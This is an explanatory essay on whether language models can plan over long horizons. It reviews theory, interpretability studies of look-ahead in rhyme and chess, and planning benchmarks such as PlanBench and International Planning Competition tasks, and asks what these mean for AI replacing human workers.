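# Whether large language models can plan over long periods, and whether replacing human workers needs another breakthrough

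## What is claimed, and what the words mean

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Companies also use them as agents, which work through a task in many steps, using software tools, without human input between steps. Researchers disagree about how much human work such agents can take over. Many think that the current kind of language model cannot plan reliably over long stretches of work, and that no AI system will take over a person's job until someone finds at least one new idea about how to build or train it.

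Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind and until recently its chief executive, expressed a version of this view in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. He said that people will spend four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years, and that current systems can make short-term plans but cannot plan like that. He thought "one or two more big breakthroughs" would probably be needed before artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), by December 2026 he thought AGI was perhaps only a few years away and named consistency and originality as the missing pieces.

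AGI in his sense is a very high bar, though: a system with every cognitive ability that humans have, up to Einstein's and Mozart's. A payroll clerk gets by with less. It could be true that AGI needs a breakthrough and false that replacing the clerk does, so the claim about jobs needs an argument of its own. It runs like this:

1. Present language models lack robust long-horizon planning: they cannot choose and revise a long course of action reliably enough for anyone to leave them to it.
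2. An AI system needs robust long-horizon planning to replace a worker.
3. More of the present method will not supply it.

Therefore another breakthrough has to come first.

Any one of the premises could be false while the other two are true. Perhaps current agents already plan well enough and fail for more ordinary reasons, such as misreading a screen. Perhaps they plan badly but it matters little, because a manager can split the job into short pieces and check the result of each. Or perhaps the weakness does matter, but bigger models with more training will fix it. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, takes roughly this last position in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*.

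The conclusion could also be true because models lack abilities other than planning, which the argument leaves out. Hassabis lists continual learning and better memory, along with planning, among the problems still to solve. A system that planned very well but never learned how its employer liked things done might still be unable to replace the person who had the job.

### Language models and reasoning models

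A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are units of text, often part of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the lengthened text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

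P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until the network gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, which makes a large difference. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) cites a result in which human raters liked a small model with this further training as much as one over a hundred times larger without it.

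A model's weights normally don't change once it is in use. Anything new it needs for a job has to fit into its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. According to Aschenbrenner, the window grew from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and more than a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The number of successive computing steps for each token is therefore the same, however hard the question is. In 2024 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *ChatGPT Can’t Plan. This Matters* that a network that runs straight through, with no way to go back and try something else, cannot simulate the future, and that no amount of size or training will make it plan. But each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text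 can hold intermediate results and the process as a whole is a loop.

Reasoning models use that loop to write out long working before they answer. Aschenbrenner compares the older way of using a model to making someone do mathematics by saying the first thing that comes to mind. He estimates that, on mathematics and reasoning problems, letting the model write down its steps could help as much as a more than tenfold increase in computing power. Early users got this effect by asking for the steps. Developers now train for it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training makes the kind of working that led to good scores more likely. In such working, the model often tries an approach, finds a mistake in it and starts again.

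Aschenbrenner also converts tokens into working time. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and a few million tokens come to a few months. In mid-2024 he estimated that models could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, or a few minutes' worth, before they went off course or got stuck. The conversion is rough and works only if the millionth token advances the job as much as the hundredth, which is a large part of what people dispute.

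### Agents and scaffolds

Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The software around the model, called the scaffold, puts the request into the context window together with a list of commands the model may use. The model writes text containing a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the contents of the file to the context. The model writes again, perhaps an edit and then a command to rerun the test. This repeats until the model writes that the work is finished or the agent reaches its limit on time or money. On a long job the context window fills up, so a scaffold may have the model keep notes in files, or replace older material with a summary.

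In more elaborate scaffolds, one copy of a model drafts a plan, another proposes solutions and a third criticises them. The gains can be large. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software repairs, by itself and 14 to 23% inside the scaffold of an early coding agent called Devin. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the base model of GPT-4 scored 5% on METR's own agent tasks and the version OpenAI released scored 20%. Better training, tools and scaffolding on the same base raised the score to nearly 40%. Those models are long out of date, but the results show that a test of a bare model can badly understate what an agent built on it will do.

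### What planning is

Planning has an exact meaning in classical AI research. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built a planning program called STRIPS in 1971, and most formal languages for planning problems still descend from the one it used. A problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can be performed, and effects, the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's preconditions met when its turn comes.

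Suppose you want to post a book to a friend. At the start, the book is on a table beside an open, unlabelled box. The goal is to have the box in the post with the book inside.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put the book in the box | The box is open | The book is in the box |
| Tape the box shut | The box is open | The box is shut |
| Stick on the label | The box is shut | The box has a label |
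| Hand the box in at the post office | The box is shut and has a label | The box is in the post |

These four actions can be put in 24 different orders, and only the order in the table works. Someone who did whatever was possible next might start by taping up the empty box, then label it and post it, all without breaking a rule. No action on the list opens a taped box, so the first mistake cannot be undone. Avoiding it means working out in advance what each action will make possible or impossible later. This work grows quickly. With ten possible actions at every step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps, so a planning program needs a way to discard nearly all of them without examining them.

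Executing a plan is a different skill from making one. Someone who is given the four steps in the right order can post the book without planning anything, and writing a good plan doesn't guarantee being able to carry it out. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans for the real world. Readers disputed this forecast at the time. An agent could fulfil it and still fail at the twentieth step of its own plan.

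Real work rarely comes with a list of the conditions each action requires. Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, a short essay from a company that makes AI research tools, treats a plan as closer to a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation that might arise. The planner can observe only part of the situation and has limited time to think, so planning includes deciding what to find out and when to stop thinking. Such plans are also hard to evaluate. A sound plan for a drug trial can fail through bad luck, and the result may take years. Elicit would therefore judge the process behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

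The essay also distinguishes between planning one's own work and making plans for other people. An agent that gets a program's tests to pass must be doing some planning of its own, and agents are improving at that. This improvement does not mean they have become equally useful to a person deciding which drugs to develop. A manager's replacement would have to be good at making plans that other people can follow and check.

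### Three things called "long"

"Long-horizon" can refer to the number of steps in a plan, the hours a task takes a person, or the months over which someone pursues a goal. The same piece of work can easily be long by one of these measures and short by another.

A task can require a long plan but take little time. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs one at a time between three pegs, takes 1,023 moves with ten discs. A person moving one disc a second would finish in about 17 minutes, and a few lines of code can print the whole solution at once.

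METR measures time horizons in hours of human work. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The measure does not include the agent's own running time or the number of decisions that depend on one another. Translating a thick manual, for example, might take a week but involve very few such decisions. The latest round is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It found continued fast growth, with weaker results on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

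Keeping a shop in profit until spring is a long task in another sense. There may be little to do on most days, but it is hard to keep pursuing the aim through interruptions, remember in March what a supplier promised in November, and notice when the plan no longer fits. Hassabis's example of the degree is a task of this kind. Failing a thousand-move puzzle or completing a programming task that would take an expert a full day is weak evidence about whether a model has this sort of persistence.

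### Replacing a worker

Aschenbrenner's essay, released on 4 June 2024 after he left OpenAI, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker". He meant an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and can work independently for weeks to complete a project. He thought three additions would turn the chatbots of the time into such an agent: the background knowledge an employee picks up in the first month, the ability to think productively for millions of tokens, and the ability to use a computer as a person does. He expected this by the end of 2027, but allowed that progress might stall at "merely expert chatbots". Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

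A "drop-in" worker is an AI system that can take over a person's job without the employer having to redesign the job around it. Aschenbrenner contrasts such a worker with weaker systems, which benefit a company only after a lot of tedious work on its procedures and software.

On this definition, the premise that replacement requires long-horizon planning looks strong for many office jobs, because those jobs as they stand include deciding what to do next week. The premise looks much weaker if the employer can rearrange the work. Ten people with agents might then do what fifteen did before, and five would lose their jobs even though the system could not fill any of those jobs by itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, describes the agents of 2025 as working more like employees than earlier AI had. In the scenario they are unreliable,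 but many companies still find uses for them.

Finishing pieces of paid work also differs from holding a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests built from realistic digital work. They expect higher scores to go with real usefulness, but they judge that even a high score would not show that AI can do a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

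### What would count as a breakthrough

AI systems can improve through scale, meaning larger networks, more data, or more computing power for training or for working on each problem. They can also improve through better engineering around the model, such as tools, memory files, checks on the output and clearer instructions. The third way is to find a new principle of learning or design. Only this third way counts as a breakthrough in the argument that replacing human workers needs another one.

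According to the abstract of a talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithms become more efficient at the same rate. Aschenbrenner's third source of progress is "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model apply abilities it already has. These changes include scaffolds and tools but also new kinds of training, so the category falls partly under engineering and partly under new principle.

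Whether reasoning models count as a breakthrough depends on where one draws the line between a breakthrough and ordinary progress. Before they appeared, Aschenbrenner guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to correct its errors and make plans. But he also wrote in a footnote that long projects would require "a new kind of training", because the internet holds few records of everything a person thought during a month of work. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of his views, McGrew considers reasoning one of the three foundations of AGI, along with transformers and large-scale pretraining (the initial training on text). Aschenbrenner thus expected a fairly modest change to produce what McGrew considers a foundation. Hassabis makes the line harder to draw by saying that scaling up "also involves innovation".

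Reinforcement learning is already part of the present method, so applying more of it to longer tasks counts as scale, even if it takes a lot of ingenuity. A better system of notes is engineering. A model whose weights kept changing usefully as it worked would be something new, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that nobody had yet worked out how to do this. He gives similar weight to world models, which predict how a situation will change when someone acts in it. He thinks long-term planning in the real world requires them. They are harder to classify because he sees the beginnings of one in existing video generators. If more training on video can produce a world model, the present method may supply it.

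## Whether a next-token predictor can look ahead

The simplest reason to doubt that a language model can plan is that it writes one token at a time. Planning requires choosing earlier steps to suit later ones, which seems hard for a system that commits to each token before it gets to the next.

Predicting one token at a time doesn't logically rule out planning. By the chain rule, the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and this holds even for text by people who planned each word. A perfect next-token predictor for grandmasters' chess games would have to give high probability to the moves grandmasters choose, so it would have to capture whatever planning contributed to them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the chain-rule defence. They object that although such a predictor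 exists in principle, training may never find it. They set aside the better-known complaint, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that small errors multiply over a long answer, because it concerns carrying out a plan, while their worry is that the model never learns to make one.

### The star-graph experiment

Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted the smallest task in which a later token settles an earlier one. They used a graph shaped like a star, in which several paths of equal length run outward from a central start and never meet. The model receives the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, which is the far end of one path. It has to write out the path between them. Here is a small case:

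- Connections: 90→25, 7→31, 4→62, 7→18, 31→4, 18→90
- Start: 7. Goal: 25
- Correct answer: 7, 18, 90, 25

Someone standing at 7 must choose between 31 and 18 and can't tell from the numbers which is right. Working backwards from the goal, 25, involves no choices, because only 90 leads to 25, only 18 leads to 90, and only 7 leads to 18. Working backwards and then reversing the result solves every puzzle of this kind.

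In standard training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model learns to produce 90, its input already includes 7, 18, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 18 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The cheat lets the model get every token after the first choice right without looking ahead.

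The cheat doesn't help the model predict the remaining token, 18, and the model has little else to learn from. It must chain several backward look-ups together, and one wrong link makes the answer no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five links, there are 100,000 possible chains. Training gives no credit for a chain that is nearly right, so nothing guides the model towards the correct one.

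The experiment came out as this account predicts. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, the older language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network of a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted their training data but did no better than chance on new graphs of the same shape, picking the right path about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later re-examination, notes that they failed even with two paths of five nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried giving the model the first step of its answer, a randomly chosen neighbour of the start. In nearly every setting, the model then followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

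Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed what the model had to predict. When they asked for the path in reverse, starting from the goal, every token became a simple look-up and even models trained from scratch solved the task. In another version, they replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless filler, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but it worked on some easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first. The same networks could therefore represent the solution, and the usual training had kept them from learning it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that something similar happens with novels, where an author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book.

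Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found that models can look a few steps ahead. They asked for only the first node on the correct path, and each model they trained saw paths of a single length. A tiny transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, which outsiders cannot train, reached seven with solved examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

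Models trained on five-step puzzles also solved some with six, seven and eight steps, but models trained on six-step puzzles never did better than guessing. The models could do the longer computation but could not discover it from the longer puzzles alone. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long searches, looked at least 15 steps ahead. In their own study, models allowed to write out the backward path before answering solved 20-step puzzles, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

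This last result makes the star graph weak evidence that today's agents can't look ahead, since they routinely write out their reasoning at length. But the experiments do show that training a model to predict good answers doesn't automatically teach it the thinking behind them.

### Fixed layers and written working

Newport's objection that a network which runs straight through cannot simulate the future has a precise counterpart in complexity theory. Theorists compare transformers with circuits that can get wider, within limits, as the input grows, but keep a fixed number of layers. When the gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on, the problems these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, essentially all known results place transformers that don't write out intermediate steps inside this class.

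Transformers probably cannot solve some simple-looking problems directly. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives an example that matters for planning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot directly determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected if the graph can be arbitrarily large. Following a longer chain of connections takes more successive steps, but the network always has the same number available.

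Making the network wider doesn't help much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with input length. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't help either if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For a million-token input, that would allow about 20 tokens of working.

Transformers can solve more problems when they can write out more intermediate steps. According to work reviewed in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With unlimited steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

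The proofs work roughly by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine, which repeatedly reads a symbol on a tape, writes a symbol, moves along the tape and updates its internal state. The transformer writes tokens that record each change. At each step, it uses those tokens to recover the machine's state and current symbol, then writes the next change. A fixed number of layers can compute each step, so a longer calculation only needs more tokens.

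These proofs concern what a model can compute when given extra steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that they don't show that a model can learn to use those steps well. Real models also have finite context windows and make mistakes. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses designs that get more steps without producing text, by running the same layers repeatedly.

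The fixed-depth limit concerns what happens as problems grow without bound, so it doesn't explain why a large network would stop at seven steps on a small star graph. Small transformers have managed 15 steps with the right training examples, so the ceiling Xu and colleagues found looks mostly like a problem of learning.

### Theorems about plans

Three works from 2026 apply theory of this sort directly to planning. The most careful, *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026), is about checking plans, which is easier than finding them. It asks whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to recognise valid long ones.

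Sarrof and colleagues find that whether a transformer can learn to check long plans depends on the actions in them. Suppose a plan consists of putting coloured balls into a bag and taking them out. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there, or removing one that isn't, the model can tell whether the bag contains red by counting. It starts with one if red was there at the start and zero if not, adds the insertions and subtracts the removals. Transformers can count across a text of any length, and the researchers prove that they can learn to check plans of this kind. The same is true of domains in which nothing that becomes true ever stops being true. But if the rules allow red to be added when it is already there, counting no longer works, and the model has to find the last action that affected red. For some domains like this, and for some where an action's effect depends on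 the situation, the theory predicts that what a model learns on short plans will not carry over to long ones.

The guarantee assumes an idealised form of training, in which models trained on longer and longer plans settle on a single algorithm. The theorems are also only about a network that judges the plan directly. The negative results therefore don't apply to an agent that can write down what is in the bag after every action, or run a short program that checks the plan. The positive results are useful because many standard test domains in planning research are well-behaved.

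In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) studied how much text a model should have in front of it as it works. They put a small transformer in a loop with an external memory divided into blocks. At each turn, the transformer reads one block, writes actions and new blocks, and selects the block to read next. It solved more than 99% of problems in two puzzles, restacking blocks and sorting a pile of pancakes by flipping the top of the pile. A variant that kept its instructions in a stack solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. However, the training examples spelled out a known strategy for each puzzle, so this was closer to executing a procedure than to inventing one.

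Their theorem compares this arrangement with one where all the earlier text stays in view. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step when the model sees only what is relevant, and c the greatest chance that it recovers from an earlier error. Over a long run, the probability that the result is wrong is then at least

1 − c / (c + ε)

With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.09, that comes to 10%. As irrelevant text accumulates, the error rate at each step in their analysis rises towards 1 − 1/V, the rate for random guessing from a vocabulary of V tokens.

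The theorem requires c plus the error rate to stay below 1. If the error rate approaches 1 − 1/V, then c can be no larger than 1/V, which is one in 100,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The pessimistic half of the theorem therefore covers only systems that almost never recover from a mistake. An agent that runs tests and reads the error messages recovers more often than that. The advice to keep irrelevant material out of the context still seems sound, and scaffolds that replace old text with notes or summaries already follow it, though they risk losing things that matter.

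The strongest claim comes from *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong. Guo assumes that a network's depth and width limit how much information each reasoning step can move, and derives a ceiling on accurate reasoning from those two numbers, along with bounds on planning. Across twelve transformer designs, the measured ceiling was between 19 and 31. Further training on solutions of optimal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

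The ceiling of about 30 steps is better read as a limit on how much a transformer can keep track of unaided than as a limit on every system built on one. The transformer in Futuhi and Sturtevant's loop got through a million moves because it kept its place in an outside memory and only had to solve a short problem at a time. The distinction matters because much ordinary work requires planning more than 30 steps. Guo draws a compatible practical lesson, citing systems with tools that beat the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on a software benchmark at about a third of the cost per task.

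### Look-ahead inside trained networks

Other researchers have examined the internals of trained networks and found that these look ahead without writing anything down, but not far. In the clearest cases, the networks look ahead to the end of a line of verse, typically about eight tokens away, or a few moves ahead in chess.

The best-known case comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its researchers had guessed that Claude wrote rhymes word by word, without much forethought. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this guess on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

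To see what happened in between, they used a second, more interpretable network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

A feature can be active without affecting the output, so Lindsey and colleagues changed the features to see what happened. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. After a first line about grey clouds and rain, adding the feature for "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green." In the carrot poem, the intervention had an effect only at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

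The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" feature made a comparison more likely, which led the model to include "like a" in the line. This is a modest but real form of planning, because the model selects the final word first and then generates words that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead. That conclusion seems right, though one line of verse can't support a much stronger one.

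It is less clear whether other models do the same. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the model's activity at the end of the first line. The second line then tended to end with the new rhyme, and its middle often changed too. With Gemma 2 9B, "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light". They concluded that this kind of planning is universal and starts at around a billion parameters.

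Two later studies suggest that they were too quick to generalise. A model could write most of the line without planning the rhyme, then use the previous line to find the right sound as it nears the end. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found roughly this in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line changed the last word of the second in the larger models, but the new middle of the second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the old middle did. The study did find planning over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest of these models internally represented "accountant" and so wrote "an" rather than "a". Models of up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a".

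*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models contain information about a coming rhyme and whether they use it. In the larger models of three families, Ma and Rui could predict the rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. On ordinary prose, model activity predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone. The method could miss a broader plan, such as where a paragraph is heading, but the results give no sign that models routinely choose specific words far in advance.

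Hanna and Ameisen, building on Bachmann and Nagarajan, offer a reason why such planning might be rare. In ordinary training, a model that fails to prepare for a later word is still given the correct preceding text, so training penalizes the failure only slightly. Reinforcement learning makes the model continue from its own text, and may therefore push it harder to plan.

Chess gives a cleaner test, because the best line of play is known. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They switched off the search and kept the network, a transformer that picks a move in a single pass. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

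For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position while replacing its activity on one square, in one layer, with activity from the altered position. This made little difference for most squares, but it had a large effect for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. In one layer, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. A simple classifier could also predict that future move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

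Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). The seventh, which is the player's fourth move counting the one about to be played, seems to be near the network's limit. Cruz also found signs that the network considers alternative lines. When the squares needed for one line were disturbed, the network often switched to the other.

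This shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead within a single pass. It doesn't show that predicting text teaches a transformer to do so, since Leela's network learned from moves that a search program had already explored in depth. A network can also find a good plan and not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but later layers overrode it, usually because the winning move was a sacrifice and the network had learned to prefer safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal activity away from that preference, it output the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

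## Finding a plan in puzzles and planning tests

A network that can look a few moves ahead may still be unable to find a twenty-step plan, though it might find one by reasoning in writing. Researchers test this with problems from classical planning research, where a program can check every answer.

### How a planning test works

In Blocksworld, the best-known of these problems, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can lift a block only if no other block is on top. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

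The fastest way to make progress is to put B on C straight away, which achieves half of the goal in two actions. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of the tower and the hand has to take the tower apart again. The shortest solution begins by moving C out of the way:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Feast C from A | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
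| 2 | Put C on the table | Succumb C | All three on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | A in the hand |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | A on B, B on C |

The model receives the rules, the starting position and the goal as text, and has to write out the whole plan. A program then checks the plan by running it on a simulated table.

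The third column gives the same solution in Mystery Blocksworld, where the actions and facts have misleading names. A block "craves" the block beneath it, and an empty hand is "harmony". The rules still state exactly when each action is possible and what it changes, so a classical planning program does equally well on both versions. A language model's training text includes a lot about stacking blocks but almost nothing about one block craving another. If the model solves the ordinary version by recalling similar solutions, it should do much worse on the renamed one. A smaller drop is harder to interpret, because strange names also make the rules harder to follow, as they would for a person.

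### The record from 2022 to 2026

The renamed problems are part of PlanBench, a set of tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) reported that InstructGPT-3, an early instruction-following model, solved 6.8% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 34.3%.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that two years later the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6%. The problems were small, with three to five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. On the Mystery version, none of the ordinary models reached 5%. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the researchers gave it a key that translated the strange words back into blocks and tables, which is hard to explain if the model was working from the rules.

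Kambhampati concluded that language models don't plan. His group thinks they retrieve something close to a plan they have seen, which works if the new problem is similar enough. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also offer an explanation of why so many people had thought otherwise. Models know a lot about planning, so they can produce a sensible list when asked for a wedding plan. But nobody checks whether the steps fit together without one undoing another, which is the hard part. The researchers add that models can't fix a bad plan by criticising it. When GPT-4 checked its own answers to a problem similar to map colouring, its results got worse because it rejected correct answers.

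OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. When they replaced the names with random strings, in case its training data had included the Mystery wording, it still solved 37.3%. Earlier models had scored zero or close to it. They called the improvement "quantum", but on 110 larger problems, which needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

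These results are now old. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder problems and has since been updated with models from 2026. It compares language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The language models had one attempt at each task and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes and one processor core. The classical planners included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's 2023 track for finding any valid plan.

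| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Language models can now plan in puzzles whose rules are fully written down. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the competition winner, and almost as many when every name was a random string. Recall may have helped a little, since the model often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone in its written reasoning. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after the renaming.

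Language models are still uneven planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. They add that a classical planner often needs only seconds on an ordinary processor, while the models need clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. The comparison counted any valid plan, however long.

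Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied plan length in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). They noticed that Blocksworld, with the table as the centre and each tower as an arm, resembles the star graphs on which simple next-token training fails. Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, found the shortest possible plans for problems with more than 100 blocks to collect and stack, even after the researchers had disguised the blocks as an abstract graph. Its reasoning grew by about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, which suggests that it worked through the towers one by one.

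This result is weaker than it sounds because each tower contained at most one block that the model needed, so it could clear each tower without considering the others. When the researchers put two such blocks in each tower, the model still solved roughly 58% of the problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. The 21% is also hard to reconcile with their statement that the successful plans tracked the shortest length almost perfectly. The classical method for finding shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

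Smaller and older models still show the weaknesses that PlanBench exposed. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems, a quarter at a time. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40% with all of them replaced.

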